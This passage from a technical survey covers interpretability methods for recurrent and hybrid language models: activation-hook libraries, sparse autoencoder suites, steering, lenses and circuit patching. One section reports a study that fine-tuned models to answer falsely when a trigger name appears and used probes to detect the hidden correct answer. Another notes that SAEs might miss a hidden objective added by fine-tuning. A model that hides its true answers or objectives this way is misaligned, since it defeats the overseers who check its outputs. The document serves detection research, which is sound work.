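The libraries differ more in how much they assume about what activations mean than in how they obtain them. The assumption that `hook_out` is the residual stream after a layer holds for almost any model with a residual stream. Analyses that rely on attention make a much stronger assumption. For example, TransformerLens can calculate composition scores, which use the weight matrices of two attention heads to estimate how strongly the output of one feeds into the queries, keys or values of the other. In a Gated DeltaNet layer, a convolution, a rescaling and an erasure come between those matrices and the result. Multiplying the matrices would still produce a number, but researchers couldn't interpret it in the same way without further work.

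| Library | Access to activations | Shared names | Analysis functions that assume attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| HookedTransformer | Only in models rewritten into its own implementation | The same in every supported model | Many, along with parts of the default weight processing |
| TransformerBridge | In Hugging Face models with an adapter; inside Gated DeltaNet layers, mostly during prefill | The same for the residual stream; different inside recurrent layers | Available for softmax layers; the substitute grid is sound for Mamba-2, but the April 2026 formula for Gated DeltaNet omits erasure |
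| nnsight | At the boundaries of any PyTorch module, on local hardware or on models that NDIF hosts | None; users write each model's own paths | None required; users write their own |
| nnterp | Through nnsight | Standard names for the parts of a transformer | Access to attention probabilities where the model provides them |
| pyvene | In PyTorch modules, including recurrent networks | For the model families it recognises | None required for an intervention |

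## What are pretrained sparse autoencoder suites tied to?

Each sparse autoencoder (SAE) fits the activations at one place in one set of weights, so a group has to replace most of its SAEs whenever it changes models. By contrast, it can usually repair its libraries when a new kind of model comes out. The architecture matters less, at least for SAEs on the residual stream. Alibaba's Qwen team used one recipe to train such SAEs on a transformer family and a hybrid family. The recurrent state inside a hybrid is a harder case, and the main attempt at a dictionary for it is a single preprint with mixed results.

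### Training an SAE

Researchers first choose a site, such as the residual stream after layer 20. They run the model on a large amount of text and collect the activation vector x at that site for every token. The SAE then learns to rebuild each vector from a few entries of its dictionary, while the language model's weights stay fixed.

The encoder computes one number per dictionary entry, and a sparsity rule sets most of these numbers to zero. Suppose there are only four numbers: 0.9, 0.4, 0.05 and −0.3. A plain ReLU keeps the three positive ones. A TopK rule keeps the k largest, so with k = 2 it keeps 0.9 and 0.4. JumpReLU keeps each number that exceeds its entry's learned threshold, so with a threshold of 0.5 for every entry it keeps only 0.9. The decoder builds the reconstruction x̂ from the remaining numbers.

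Training then minimises

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · P(f)

where f is the list of surviving numbers and P is a penalty for using too many of them. With a plain ReLU, P is usually the sum of the entries. That discourages unnecessary entries, but it also shrinks the ones that ought to be large. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, point out that TopK and JumpReLU do more to separate the choice of active entries from the estimate of their size. TopK fixes the number of active entries directly, and JumpReLU SAEs usually penalise the count. A count changes in jumps and has no useful gradient, so the thresholds have to be trained with an approximation.

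Researchers commonly measure how much of the variation in x the reconstruction x̂ captures, then replace x with x̂ in the model to see how much worse its predictions become. The second test is more informative because even a small reconstruction error can fall on a direction that later layers depend on.

### Why a dictionary fits one layer of one model

Nothing in this procedure would make one model's dictionary fit another model. The most obvious obstacle is vector size. A residual stream vector has 2,048 numbers in Qwen3-1.7B and 4,096 in Qwen3-8B, so an encoder for one model cannot take the other's vectors as input.

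Equal sizes would not make an SAE transferable between models, because a model's coordinates are largely arbitrary. Suppose a model has a stream of just two numbers, and the first is large when the text is French. Suppose we then rotate the output of every matrix that writes to the stream by 90 degrees, and undo the rotation in every matrix that reads from it. RMSNorm, the normalisation in many recent models, rescales a vector based only on its length once its learned scales are folded into the next matrix, so the rotated model gives exactly the same predictions as the original. But the second number is now the one that is large for French, and an SAE trained on the original model would miss it because it detects French from the first. Two models trained separately differ by much more than a rotation, and nothing in their training aligns their coordinates.

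A suite therefore becomes much less useful with every new model, even when the architecture is unchanged. Google DeepMind published Gemma Scope for its Gemma 2 models in 2024, and had to train a second suite for Gemma 3. Researchers' labels for individual features in the first suite did not carry over either. A group that moves from Gemma 2 to a hybrid model loses its SAEs, but it would also have lost them by moving to Gemma 3.

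### Reuse in fine-tuned variants, other layers and other models

Reusing an SAE works best when the model's weights have changed only a little. For the chat versions of Gemma 3, McDougall and colleagues started from their base-model SAEs and fine-tuned them on activations from the chat models' own responses to user prompts. They report that this sped up training, and earlier work at DeepMind had found that this kind of transfer typically keeps most of an SAE's features. Researchers can also compare each chat SAE with its base counterpart to study how fine-tuning changed the model.

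In *Qwen-Scope*, the report on the Qwen team's suite, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2026) went further and used base-model dictionaries on fine-tuned models without adapting them. They identified features that grow stronger when a model gets stuck repeating itself. During reinforcement learning, they amplified these features in one response per group, so that the model would produce bad examples and learn to avoid them. Repetition fell much faster than in ordinary training in all three Qwen3 models they tried. The features evidently still had their effect after fine-tuning, though this is little evidence that the thousands of other entries in the dictionaries did too.

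He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) directly on instruction-tuned Qwen3 models because those are closer to what people deploy. They did not test whether SAEs trained on the base models would have worked as well. This matters for safety work because a base-model SAE may have no feature for something that fine-tuning introduced, such as a hidden objective.

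Layers of one model share a residual stream, so their dictionaries overlap. When McDougall and colleagues tried to build a multi-layer dictionary by joining single-layer ones, entries from different layers often stood for roughly the same concept, and they had to skip the near-duplicates. An SAE may therefore be partly usable at a neighbouring layer, but the stream's contents change with depth, and the suites still provide a separate SAE for each layer.

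There is much less evidence that SAEs transfer between separately trained models. A group can test this by running the old SAE on the new model's activations and applying the two tests above. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) offers another quick check, based on mathematical conditions that a dictionary should satisfy if it fits the data.

Even two SAEs trained on the same activations can learn different dictionaries. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls an SAE identifiable if independent training runs on unlimited data would give approximately the same dictionary, apart from the order and sign of its entries, and describes several common properties of SAEs that make this hard to establish. This is one reason a published suite is useful as a common reference. For example, in one of the Qwen team's dictionaries, feature 6159 is active on Chinese text,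 and suppressing it removed stray Chinese from an English answer. Anyone with the same files can check that claim, but a group with its own SAE would first have to find the equivalent feature, if there is one.

### The main suites

Gemma Scope made large SAE suites a shared resource, and Llama Scope did the same for Llama 3.1 8B in the same year. The table's details of Gemma Scope come from AlphaNeural's *gemma scope*, a copy of Google's model card, and those of Llama Scope come from the comparison by He and colleagues. Width is the number of entries in a dictionary.

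| Suite | Models | Layers | Sites | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope (2024) | Gemma 2 2B, 9B and 27B | All for 2B and 9B; three for 27B | Residual stream, attention output, MLP output | 16K to 1M |
| Llama Scope (2024) | Llama 3.1 8B | All | Residual stream, attention output, MLP output | 32K and 128K |
| Gemma Scope 2 (2025) | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B | All | Residual stream, attention output, MLP output | 16K and 256K; up to 1M at four layers per model |
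| Qwen-Scope (May 2026) | Qwen3 1.7B, 8B and 30B-A3B; Qwen3.5 2B, 9B, 27B and 35B-A3B | All | Residual stream | 32K to 128K |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAEs (June 2026) | Instruction-tuned Qwen3 1.7B, 4B and 8B | All for 1.7B and 4B; the first nine for 8B | All three for 1.7B and 4B; residual stream for 8B | 16K and 65K |

In June 2026, He and colleagues had not yet released the Qwen3-Instruct weights, but promised them in the coming months.

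One of the SAEs for Qwen3.5-9B has 65,536 dictionary entries of 4,096 numbers each and an encoder of the same size, for a total of about 537 million weights. A set of these covering all 32 layers has about 17 billion weights, nearly twice as many as the model.

Some parts of the older suites depend more on attention than residual-stream SAEs do. Gemma Scope 2 also includes transcoders, which are trained to reproduce what an MLP computes rather than to reconstruct their own input. Researchers use them to trace how one feature leads to another. McDougall and colleagues explain that holding the attention patterns fixed makes the direct connections between transcoder features linear, so tracing is much easier. A Gated DeltaNet layer has no softmax pattern to hold fixed. A researcher would have to freeze the keys, queries, write strengths and fading factors instead, and deal separately with the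 short convolution that the values pass through. The transcoder could stay the same, since a hybrid's MLPs are ordinary, but the tracing method would need new work.

Attention-output SAEs would need a new site in the recurrent layers, such as the layer's output, and none of the five suites provides one. Even in a transformer, Qwen3-1.7B, He and colleagues found that SAEs on attention outputs preserved the model's predictions less well than those on the residual stream or the MLP outputs. A larger dictionary made the attention results less stable.

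### What Qwen-Scope shows about hybrids

The Qwen team used the same method to train residual-stream SAEs on every layer of Qwen3, a transformer, and Qwen3.5, a hybrid. For each token, the SAE keeps only the 50 or 100 features with the largest values. A loss term with a weight of 1/32 discourages dead features, which no longer activate on any text. The team also excluded activations with extremely large norms.

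Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B are the most closely matched pair. Both have a stream of 4,096 numbers, and their SAEs have the same width and sparsity settings. Supporting a hybrid seems to have taken almost no extra work, at least in the recipe. The outliers the team had to exclude were most common in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, both transformers, so the hybrids may have been slightly easier in this respect.

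The report gives little evidence on whether the hybrid SAEs are equally good. Its only result that covers them is a general remark that almost all the released SAEs ended training with a negligible number of dead features, but an SAE without dead features can still reconstruct the residual stream badly. For the Qwen3.5 SAEs, the report doesn't give reconstruction error, the change in the model's loss, interpretability scores for the features, or steering results.

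Deng and colleagues mostly used the transformers in their experiments. They classified text as toxic if any of a few features became active anywhere in it. On English text, this rule reached an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) above 0.90 in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B. They also looked for safety-related features that their fine-tuning data never activated, and generated new examples to activate them. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 4,000 of these examples and 4,000 ordinary safety examples. The resulting model was 77.75 per cent accurate at refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, compared with 71.75 per cent after fine-tuning on 8,000 ordinary examples. They used Qwen3, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 to test a method for reducing unwanted switches between languages. They also compared benchmarks by the features they activate, using 26 checkpoints that they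 do not identify.

Outsiders could fill much of this gap with the released files. They could repeat the toxicity test on Qwen3.5-9B, or compare reconstruction in the two models of similar size. The reconstruction comparison would mix the effect of the architecture with other changes between the generations, such as the training data. Comparing the Gated DeltaNet layers with the softmax layers inside Qwen3.5-9B would avoid that. But the residual stream after any layer contains everything that earlier layers added, so the measured difference between the two kinds of layer might be small even if they behave very differently.

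### What the residual stream leaves out

A residual-stream SAE describes what a model represents at one token position. In a hybrid, the recurrent state carries much of the information from one position to the next. Information can stay there for hundreds of tokens, and an SAE on the residual stream cannot detect it until a later query retrieves it into the stream.

Transformers also store information outside the residual stream, in the KV cache, but they compute each cached key and value from the stream at a single position. A researcher can therefore multiply a feature direction by the value matrix to see, up to normalisation, what the feature adds to the stored value. Gated DeltaNet also computes each new key and value from the stream, but it then merges them into a shared state, so the final memory doesn't correspond to any single position's activation.

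A researcher could flatten the state into a vector and train an ordinary SAE on it. Each dictionary entry would then contain 16,384 numbers, as many as the state itself. An entry could also be any matrix of that size, whereas the layer only writes rank-1 matrices to the state, each a column vector multiplied by a row vector, kₜvₜᵀ. If an entry blends several writes, a researcher can't swap it with a single write to see what happens.

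### WriteSAE: a dictionary for the recurrent state

*WriteSAE* (Young, 2026) restricts the dictionary to matrices of the same shape as the layer's writes. Each entry, or atom, is a product of two vectors and needs only 256 numbers. For the main experiments, Young ran Qwen3.5-0.8B on 5,000 web texts of 1,024 tokens each and saved the recurrent states of layers 1, 9 and 17. The SAE subtracts the average state, finds the atoms that best account for the rest, keeps the strongest, and learns to minimise the reconstruction error. In the head Young studied most closely, 316 of 2,048 atoms were active on held-out text.

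The main test asks whether an atom can stand in for something the model wrote. At a position where an atom is active, Young runs the model three times with different changes:

- in the first run, the atom, scaled by its SAE activation, replaces the layer's write;
- in the second, the write is simply deleted;
- in the third, a random atom with the same coefficient takes its place.

Each run then continues through the rest of the model. Young uses KL divergence to compare the resulting next-token probabilities with those of the unmodified model. The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

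The learned atom came closer to the original than deletion did at 92.4 per cent of 4,851 positions from one head in each of the three layers. The average across the other working heads of layer 9 was similar, at 89.3 per cent. Atoms also came closer to the original than deletion did at 88.1 per cent of 2,500 positions on Mamba-2-370M, a recurrent model without softmax attention.

Deletion is a low bar, though, and the size of the improvement matters as much as how often it occurs.

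| Median KL divergence from the unmodified model | Learned atom | Write deleted | Random atom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, layer 1 | 2.07 | 2.82 | 3.58 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, layer 9 | 0.40 | 1.09 | 2.02 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, layer 17 | 1.82 | 2.58 | 3.43 |
| Mamba-2-370M, layer 24 | 0.97 | 1.62 | 2.32 |

In layers 1 and 17, the atom removed less than a third of the damage that deletion caused. Young also found that deleting every write at positions where a large class of atoms was active, across 20 passages, increased loss by only 0.005 bits per token. That is hard to reconcile with the median divergence of 1.09 from deleting a single write in the same layer.

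The special shape of the atoms may matter less than the design suggests. Young also trained an ordinary SAE on the flattened state and took the best rank-1 approximation of each entry. In layer 9 of Qwen3.5-0.8B, this beat deletion at 91.36 per cent of positions, against 91.25 per cent for WriteSAE. Young attributes this to fading, which already leaves the state dominated by a single rank-1 component. On Mamba-2 the specialised version did better, by 82.85 to 76.30 per cent. But Young treats Mamba-2's write as a diagonal matrix, whereas in the standard form given earlier the layer adds the same kind of product, kₜvₜᵀ, as Gated DeltaNet. The weaker match that Young found between atoms and writes in Mamba-2 may therefore partly reflect the choice of atom.

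The most serious limit is that the result did not hold in a larger model. In the head Young tested in Qwen3.5-4B, atoms beat deletion at 48 per cent of 600 positions, which is no better than chance. Poor training does not explain this, since the SAE had a lower reconstruction error than the one for the 0.8-billion-parameter model. Young concludes that the cause is the training objective. The SAE is trained to rebuild the whole state, which is the accumulated result of many writes, and it can get better at that without getting better at reproducing a single write, which is what the test measures.

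The atoms also change with the random seed. When Young repeated the training, fewer than 1 per cent of atoms had a close match (cosine similarity above 0.9) in another run. The number of atoms of each broad type varied by only 4 to 12 per cent, so the overall structure seems more stable than the individual atoms. A label such as "active on proper nouns" would apply only to the dictionary from one run.

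Young also claims that the dictionary transfers to Qwen3.5-4B without retraining. Amplifying features that are active at sentence boundaries reduced line breaks there from 16.8 to 11.2 per 400 tokens, while amplifying a random feature at twice that strength raised them to 19.0. If this holds up, it would be a rare case of reuse between separately trained models. I would want a replication first, because I see no obvious reason for the two models' states to share coordinates, and the experiment uses 32 heads in a layer where the smaller model has 16. Selecting the features by their activity at sentence boundaries could also explain some of the effect.

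WriteSAE, a single-author preprint, shows that a dictionary for the recurrent state is possible in a small model. It doesn't show whether anyone can make one that works in the models safety groups would want to study. Its code and checkpoints are public, but as of early October 2026 no replication or direct follow-up seems to have appeared.

### SAEs on Mamba and diffusion models

Before the Qwen suite, researchers had trained SAEs on recurrent models mostly to see whether different architectures learn the same things. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge et al., 2024) used SAEs to compare Mamba models with transformers and found that most features were similar. It also found that in Mamba, information about a token enters the recurrent state at the next position, so a researcher who looks for it at the token itself may be one position too early.

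Two dictionaries can have similar features without being interchangeable, because a comparison of this kind can match features by when they are active and ignore their directions. One common measure is the Jaccard score, which is the number of tokens on which both features are active divided by the number on which at least one is. If one feature is active on 80 tokens, another on 100, and they share 60, the score is 60/120, or 0.5.

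*Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) applies this measure to Mamba and Pythia, a family of transformers, and draws an optimistic conclusion about interpreting state space models. But its Mamba dictionary has 12,288 features, compared with 32,768 for Pythia. A larger dictionary offers more candidates for a match, so the measure may overstate the agreement. The paper also finds Mamba features that combine unrelated formatting and boundary tokens. It favours the architecture as the explanation because the mixtures follow a consistent pattern, but a dictionary too small to separate the tokens could also cause them. Training a Mamba SAE with as many features as Pythia's would be a better test.

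Researchers have also trained SAEs on diffusion language models, which fill in masked text over several steps. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (*DLM-Scope*, 2026) trained TopK SAEs on two such models, Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B, using six layers of the residual stream in each and dictionaries of 16,000 entries. For comparison, they trained matching SAEs on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B. They did not need to change the SAE itself, but they had to decide which positions to collect activations from, because at any step some are masked and others already contain text. They trained a separate SAE for each case.

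The dictionaries worked well enough that, in some early layers, replacing the activations with the SAE's reconstruction slightly improved the diffusion models' predictions, whereas it usually worsened those of the comparison transformers. The team also steered both kinds of model with individual features and scored how much of the intended concept appeared, adjusting for fluency. At the deepest layer tested, the best score was 0.38 for Dream and −0.02 for Qwen2.5. At a middle layer, Qwen2.5 scored 0.14 and Dream 0.11. These scores do not show that the diffusion model's features are better, because the team added the feature at each of 30 denoising steps, giving it many more opportunities to affect the output. Wang, Jiang and colleagues also report that features stayed stable when a diffusion model was fine-tuned.

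### What is worth rebuilding

Some researchers doubt that SAEs find the units a model uses. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* says it is unclear whether networks represent information as sums of directions, as SAEs assume. If they don't, a larger suite for a new architecture would have the same flaw. A practical objection is that SAE suites take far more resources to make than probes, which are small classifiers trained on activations, or steering vectors, which researchers can calculate from two sets of example prompts.

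A group that wants to detect or change one known behaviour may not need an SAE. On any model with a residual stream, it can subtract the average activation on one set of prompts from the average on another. In their refusal experiment, He and colleagues used such a difference, between harmful and harmless prompts, to choose the layer, then looked for an SAE feature to steer with. In Qwen3-4B, that feature raised refusals of unsafe prompts in one test set from 68.5 to 95 per cent, but refusals of safe prompts also rose, from 3.2 to 51.6 per cent. The paper does not report how well the simple difference would have worked as a steering vector.

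The best reply is that SAEs can find things nobody thought to look for. Deng and colleagues expected endless repetition and ordinary repetition, such as restating a question on request, to involve different features. But they found the same features active in both. They therefore decided against training the model to suppress those features, because that might have damaged its ability to repeat things when it should.

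Groups can also reuse their labelled text when they rebuild, because it works with any model. The toxicity experiment needed such text as well as an SAE, and a tenth of the original examples was enough to recover about 99 per cent of the classifier's performance. A group that keeps its labelled examples can therefore find many of its old concepts in a new suite with little effort, whether the new model is a transformer or a hybrid.

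Building a bigger SAE suite for the recurrent state would be premature until a training objective produces SAEs that pass the replacement test at 4 billion parameters. Young's SAE for the larger model reconstructed the state more accurately but still failed that test, so a bigger suite trained the same way could score well on reconstruction without being useful.

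## Which analysis methods have worked on recurrent and hybrid models?

Since 2024, researchers have tried many standard white-box methods on recurrent and hybrid models. Methods that read or change the residual stream have mostly worked without modification. But researchers have had to find new places to intervene, such as the recurrent state and the gates that control it, to follow information from one token to the next. Nearly all the evidence comes from small retrieval puzzles, and only one study tests anything close to detecting deception.

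### Steering, lenses and probes in Mamba and RWKV

In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) tested three interpretability methods developed for transformers on Mamba and RWKV, two recurrent architectures without softmax attention. They left out StripedHyena, a 7-billion-parameter model, because some of its blocks use attention, so their results don't cover hybrids.

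The simplest method was steering with a vector calculated as the difference between average activations. Researchers give the model each multiple-choice question twice, once with an answer that shows a certain behaviour and once with the other answer, and record the residual stream at the answer letter. The questions covered seven behaviours that matter for alignment, including refusal, sycophancy, hallucination, survival instinct and willingness to be corrected. Paulo and colleagues compared Mamba 2.8B with BTLM-3B, a transformer pretrained on the same text, and RWKV-v5 7B with Llama 2 7B.

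The steering method needed no changes, but its effects were modest. It shifted answer probabilities by at most 0.15 in Mamba, for survival instinct, and 0.2 in BTLM, for hallucination. It barely affected sycophancy or refusal in either model. On some behaviours, steering had less effect on RWKV than on Llama 2, though the effect was more consistent across layers. These figures are for the layer that worked best, so they are probably somewhat too high for both architectures.

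Paulo and colleagues did not find recurrent models easier to steer, although they had expected to because a small state holds everything the model remembers. They also computed the same difference of averages on the recurrent state and added it to the state. This worked too, but steering the stream and the state together had less effect than the sum of their separate effects, perhaps because changing the stream already alters what the model writes to its state. Steering the state may be more convenient because it may need only one change, whereas researchers normally add a steering vector at every generated token. A single change to the state just before the response made RWKV write its story in French, but the evidence is a few sample stories, with no measured success rate.

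The logit lens and the tuned lens show what a model would predict if it stopped at an intermediate layer. The logit lens applies the model's final normalisation and output matrix directly to the residual stream. The tuned lens first applies a learned linear map and offset for that layer:

TunedLens_ℓ(h) = LogitLens(A_ℓh + b_ℓ)

The tuned lens applies a learned matrix A_ℓ and bias b_ℓ to the residual stream at layer ℓ, training them so that the decoded output resembles the model's final prediction. It requires a residual stream but not attention. On Mamba models of three sizes and RWKV-v4 3B, the tuned lens predicted text better at every layer than the logit lens, which decodes the residual stream without a learned transformation. The tuned lens's predictions also improved steadily with depth, as they do in transformers. In Mamba's early layers, the logit lens mostly returned the input token.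 This happened because Mamba uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and to score them, as some transformers also do, and not because it is recurrent.

The last experiment is the most relevant to safety. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned Mamba 2.8B and BTLM-3B on eleven question-answering tasks to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and wrongly when it contained "Bob". They then trained linear probes on the residual stream, using only Alice prompts. On Bob prompts, the probes still identified the correct answer when the model gave a wrong one. On questions harder than those in their training set, the probes scored above 70 per cent AUROC, which is the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true answer above a randomly chosen false one, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Results on BTLM were similar.

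This is good evidence that a recurrent model can represent the correct answer in its residual stream while giving a different one. It is weaker evidence about deception, because the fine-tuning tied the false answers to a single word. A model that lied to achieve a goal might represent the situation differently.

### Finding circuits

A circuit is the set of components and connections that produce a particular behaviour. Researchers had already reverse-engineered one in GPT-2 Small for indirect object identification. In a typical prompt for this task, Isaac, Lucas and Lauren go to an office, Lauren and Isaac give someone a necklace, and the model should predict "Lucas". Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, looked for the corresponding circuit in mamba-370m, a 48-layer model that gets about 96 per cent of these prompts right.

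Ensign and Garriga-Alonso mainly used activation patching, which they call resample ablation, but had to change where they applied it for Mamba. In a transformer, information moves between tokens only through attention. In a Mamba layer, it can move through either a short convolution over the last few tokens or the recurrent state. The convolution feeds the state, so patching the convolution's input at every position blocks both routes. They blocked every layer this way, then restored one layer at a time until accuracy reached about 90 per cent. Every final set of restored layers included layers 15 and 39, and they always restored layer 39 first.

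They looked inside layer 39 with MambaLens, a library with hooks on the convolution, the state and the state's inputs. They separately patched the part of the convolution that reads the current token and the parts that read earlier tokens, and found that the layer moves each name one position forward before storing it. The SAE comparison of Mamba with transformers found the same shift.

They then calculated the average input to layer 39's state for each name. Subtracting one name's average and adding another's made the model favour the new name more than 95 per cent of the time. This worked when they moved averages between the first three names in the prompt, but much less well between those and the names in the second sentence. The names in the second sentence are repeats, so the model seems to represent a repeated name differently.

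Ensign and Garriga-Alonso also adapted edge attribution patching, an automated method that uses gradients to estimate how much each connection between layers contributes to the answer. Their version gives a separate score for each token position. They used it to find a sparse set of connections that kept accuracy at 85 per cent. But the method treats a whole layer as one component and does not explain what any connection does. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso do not know why the names move forward, or how the later layers turn layer 39's output into a prediction.

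Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, avoided some of this complexity by training small models from scratch on associative recall. In this task, the model sees 32 key-value pairs, then one of the keys again, and must give that key's value. Each experiment involved about 200 models, covering seven architectures and a range of settings.

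The team replaced the relevant key in the list with a wrong one, so the model could no longer answer. They then restored the original activation at one position, between the first and second layers. If restoring it at the value's position brings the answer back, the first layer has attached the key to the value, and the second layer can use that key to look up the value. This two-layer solution is called induction. If restoring it at the final position works, the first layer has found the answer by itself.

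| Architecture | Probability of correct answer, unmodified | After restoring at the value | After restoring at the final position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax attention | 100% | 100% | 4% |
| Based (short convolutions and linear attention in alternate layers) | 99% | 99% | 7% |
| Mamba | 90% | 5% | 90% |
| DeltaNet | 85% | 1% | 85% |

*Results for the widest models, with 256 numbers in the residual stream.*

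Mamba and DeltaNet are nearly as good at the task as attention, but they complete it in one layer instead of two. To find out how Mamba does this, Arora and colleagues had to intervene inside the layer, which the fast GPU version does not allow. They loaded the trained weights into a plain PyTorch version and checked that it performed equally well. They found that the convolution connects each key to what follows it, and the recurrent state then does the lookup. When they shortened the convolution so it could no longer read the previous token, Mamba failed to learn the task.

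They then designed a harder task in which a key and its value need not be next to each other. Every architecture used the same mechanism as before. But Mamba could now also learn the task without its convolution, and in that case it used the same two-layer solution as attention. So knowing a model's architecture is not enough to predict how it solves a task.

### How hybrids divide the work of retrieval

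These studies used models without softmax attention or compared pure architectures. In a hybrid, researchers also need to find out which kind of layer does each part of a task. Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026) studied this in *The Key Handoff*, using two-step questions on twelve models, including hybrids and ordinary transformers. If the ball belongs to Alice and Alice is in the garden, the model has to work out "Alice" before it can answer "Where is the ball?". They call "Alice" the key.

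Their experiment copies the residual stream at the final token from one story, the donor, to another, the recipient. In the donor, Alice is in the office, and that fact is on line 14. In the recipient, Alice is in the garden, line 14 puts Bob in the kitchen, and Carol is in the hall. The answer after patching shows what the copied vector contained:

- "office" means that it already held the donor's answer;
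- "garden" means that it held the key "Alice", which the recipient then looked up in its own facts;
- "kitchen" means that it held a pointer to line 14.

None of these explanations predicts "hall", so the team subtracts the change in its score to remove effects that raise or lower every answer. With Δℓ for the change in an answer's score, the effect of the key is

κ = Δℓ(garden) − Δℓ(hall)

and the effect of the donor's answer is

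α = Δℓ(office) − Δℓ(hall)

The team repeated this at the input to every layer, with 200 stories per task. In Nemotron-H, an 8-billion-parameter NVIDIA hybrid, κ grows until the model's last attention layer, which uses the key to find the answer. κ then falls sharply as α rises sharply. The four attention layers account for 95 per cent of the total rise in α, although 24 Mamba-2 layers also move information between tokens. On a version of the task with ordinary words, the attention layers' share was 86 per cent.

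Changing the outputs of only eight heads in that last attention layer reproduced almost all of the key's effect in Nemotron-H, and 69 to 75 per cent of it in Granite-H, an IBM hybrid.

The patches shift the probabilities of answers more reliably than they change the model's first choice. When the key and the line number pointed to different places, the key's place became Nemotron-H's first choice among seven candidates 39 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent by chance. In all twelve models, a linear probe could still detect the key after the attention layer had used it, even where patching the key no longer had any useful effect. A successful probe therefore doesn't show that the rest of the model can still use what the probe detects, and this also applies to the ordinary transformers in the study.

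In some hybrids, recurrent layers also do some of the retrieval. The recurrent layers after the last attention layer cannot pass a query back to it, but they have their own memory of the prompt. Kale and colleagues replaced that memory with one from a story in which Alice and Bob had swapped locations, and left everything else unchanged. In Nemotron-H, this multiplied the odds of Alice's new location against her old one by 2.7 on average, and the odds rose in all 200 stories. Four of the seven hybrids tested showed a similar effect, with factors from 1.3 to 2.7.

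The model's top answer usually stayed the same because the last attention layer had already given the original answer a large lead. When the team also removed that layer's update at the final token, the share of stories in which the new location became the top answer rose by 22 percentage points in Nemotron-H, but by only 1.4 points in Nemotron 3 Nano.

It is hard to predict which hybrids will retrieve information from their late recurrent layers. Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 does, but Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2, which NVIDIA pruned and distilled to make it, does not. Nemotron-H does so for places but not for numbers. Researchers would have to test each model they care about, perhaps separately for each kind of information.

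Zeng and colleagues traced an earlier part of the same process in their word-pair experiment. Copying the output of one group of Gated DeltaNet layers had redirected Qwen3.5-9B's answer in 99 per cent of cases, and it did so in 97 and 98 per cent with two other prompt formats. To find the source of that output, they ran both prompts up to the second-to-last token, copied the group's recurrent states from the first run to the second, and let the second run process its own final token. The model answered the first prompt's question 99 per cent of the time. Copying the states of the first group, or of the group just before the original one, had no effect. Changing the original group's input at the final token without changing its state also had no effect.

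The softmax layer that follows looks up the word by comparing a query with the keys of the listed words. When Zeng and colleagues took the query from a run without the Gated DeltaNet group, the layer chose the right pair only about half the time. When they took the keys from such a run and kept the normal query, it always chose correctly. The recurrent layers therefore help form the query, and softmax attention does the lookup. This agrees with the main result in *The Key Handoff*, which used a different task and mostly different models.

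Patching has to cover enough layers at once. In Qwen3.5-9B, copying the output of any single layer in a group of three never changed the answer, but copying all three did. No single group was enough in Qwen3.5-27B or Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, where copying several groups together redirected 98 and 75 per cent of answers respectively. Testing one component at a time would have found nothing in these larger models except the first layers that every lookup needs.

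Aside from its recurrence, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B is complicated to analyze because it is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, points out that patching such a model can change which experts later layers use. Researchers then struggle to separate the effect of the patched activation from the effect of the new experts.

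### Moving a block from Qwen to Granite

Zeng and colleagues also moved the group of recurrent layers that forms the query, along with its MLPs, between Qwen3.5, which uses Gated DeltaNet, and Granite 4.0, which uses Mamba-2. The two model families come from different companies and represent information in different coordinates, so the group's input and output must be translated.

For the translation, the team fitted linear maps with ridge regression on paired activations. If xᵢ and yᵢ are a pair of activations, one from each model, ridge regression chooses the matrix M that minimises

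Σᵢ‖Mxᵢ − yᵢ‖² + λ‖M‖²

where the second term keeps the entries of M small. Neither model's own weights changed. But the procedure still involves fitting, because a map from a stream of 4,096 numbers, such as Qwen3.5-9B's, has millions of weights. The paper gives no further details of the fit, such as how many pairs the team used.

The maps alone could have produced the accuracy, so the team ran three controls: removing the receiving model's block without replacing it, putting a linear map in its place, and inserting the donor's block with its recurrent layers silenced. The table gives the accuracy in each case.

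| Donor and receiving model | Block removed | Linear map only | Donor block without recurrence | Full donor block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B to Granite4.0-1B | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.92 |
| Granite4.0-1B to Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3.5-9B to Granite4.0-7B | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.94 |
| Granite4.0-7B to Qwen3.5-9B | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.46 |

The controls make it likely that the donor's recurrent computation produced the first three results. The fourth result is much weaker. The team measured Qwen3.5-9B just after the softmax layer so that later layers could not correct the answer. The intact model scored only 0.75 there. In Granite4.0-7B, two blocks share the job, with a softmax layer between them, and the team inserted the two blocks without that layer.

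This is the best evidence so far that two kinds of recurrent layer can do the same job in the same way. But the task is just choosing one of eight word pairs, and the transfer is weak evidence about whether a probe or an SAE trained on Qwen would work on Granite after a similar translation.

### Patching gates and deleting layers

Some of the useful places to intervene in a recurrent model have no equivalent in an ordinary transformer. In Mamba-2, a gate Δₜ controls both how much of the old state fades and how strongly the layer writes the new token. The fading factor is

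αₜ = exp(ΔₜA), with A negative

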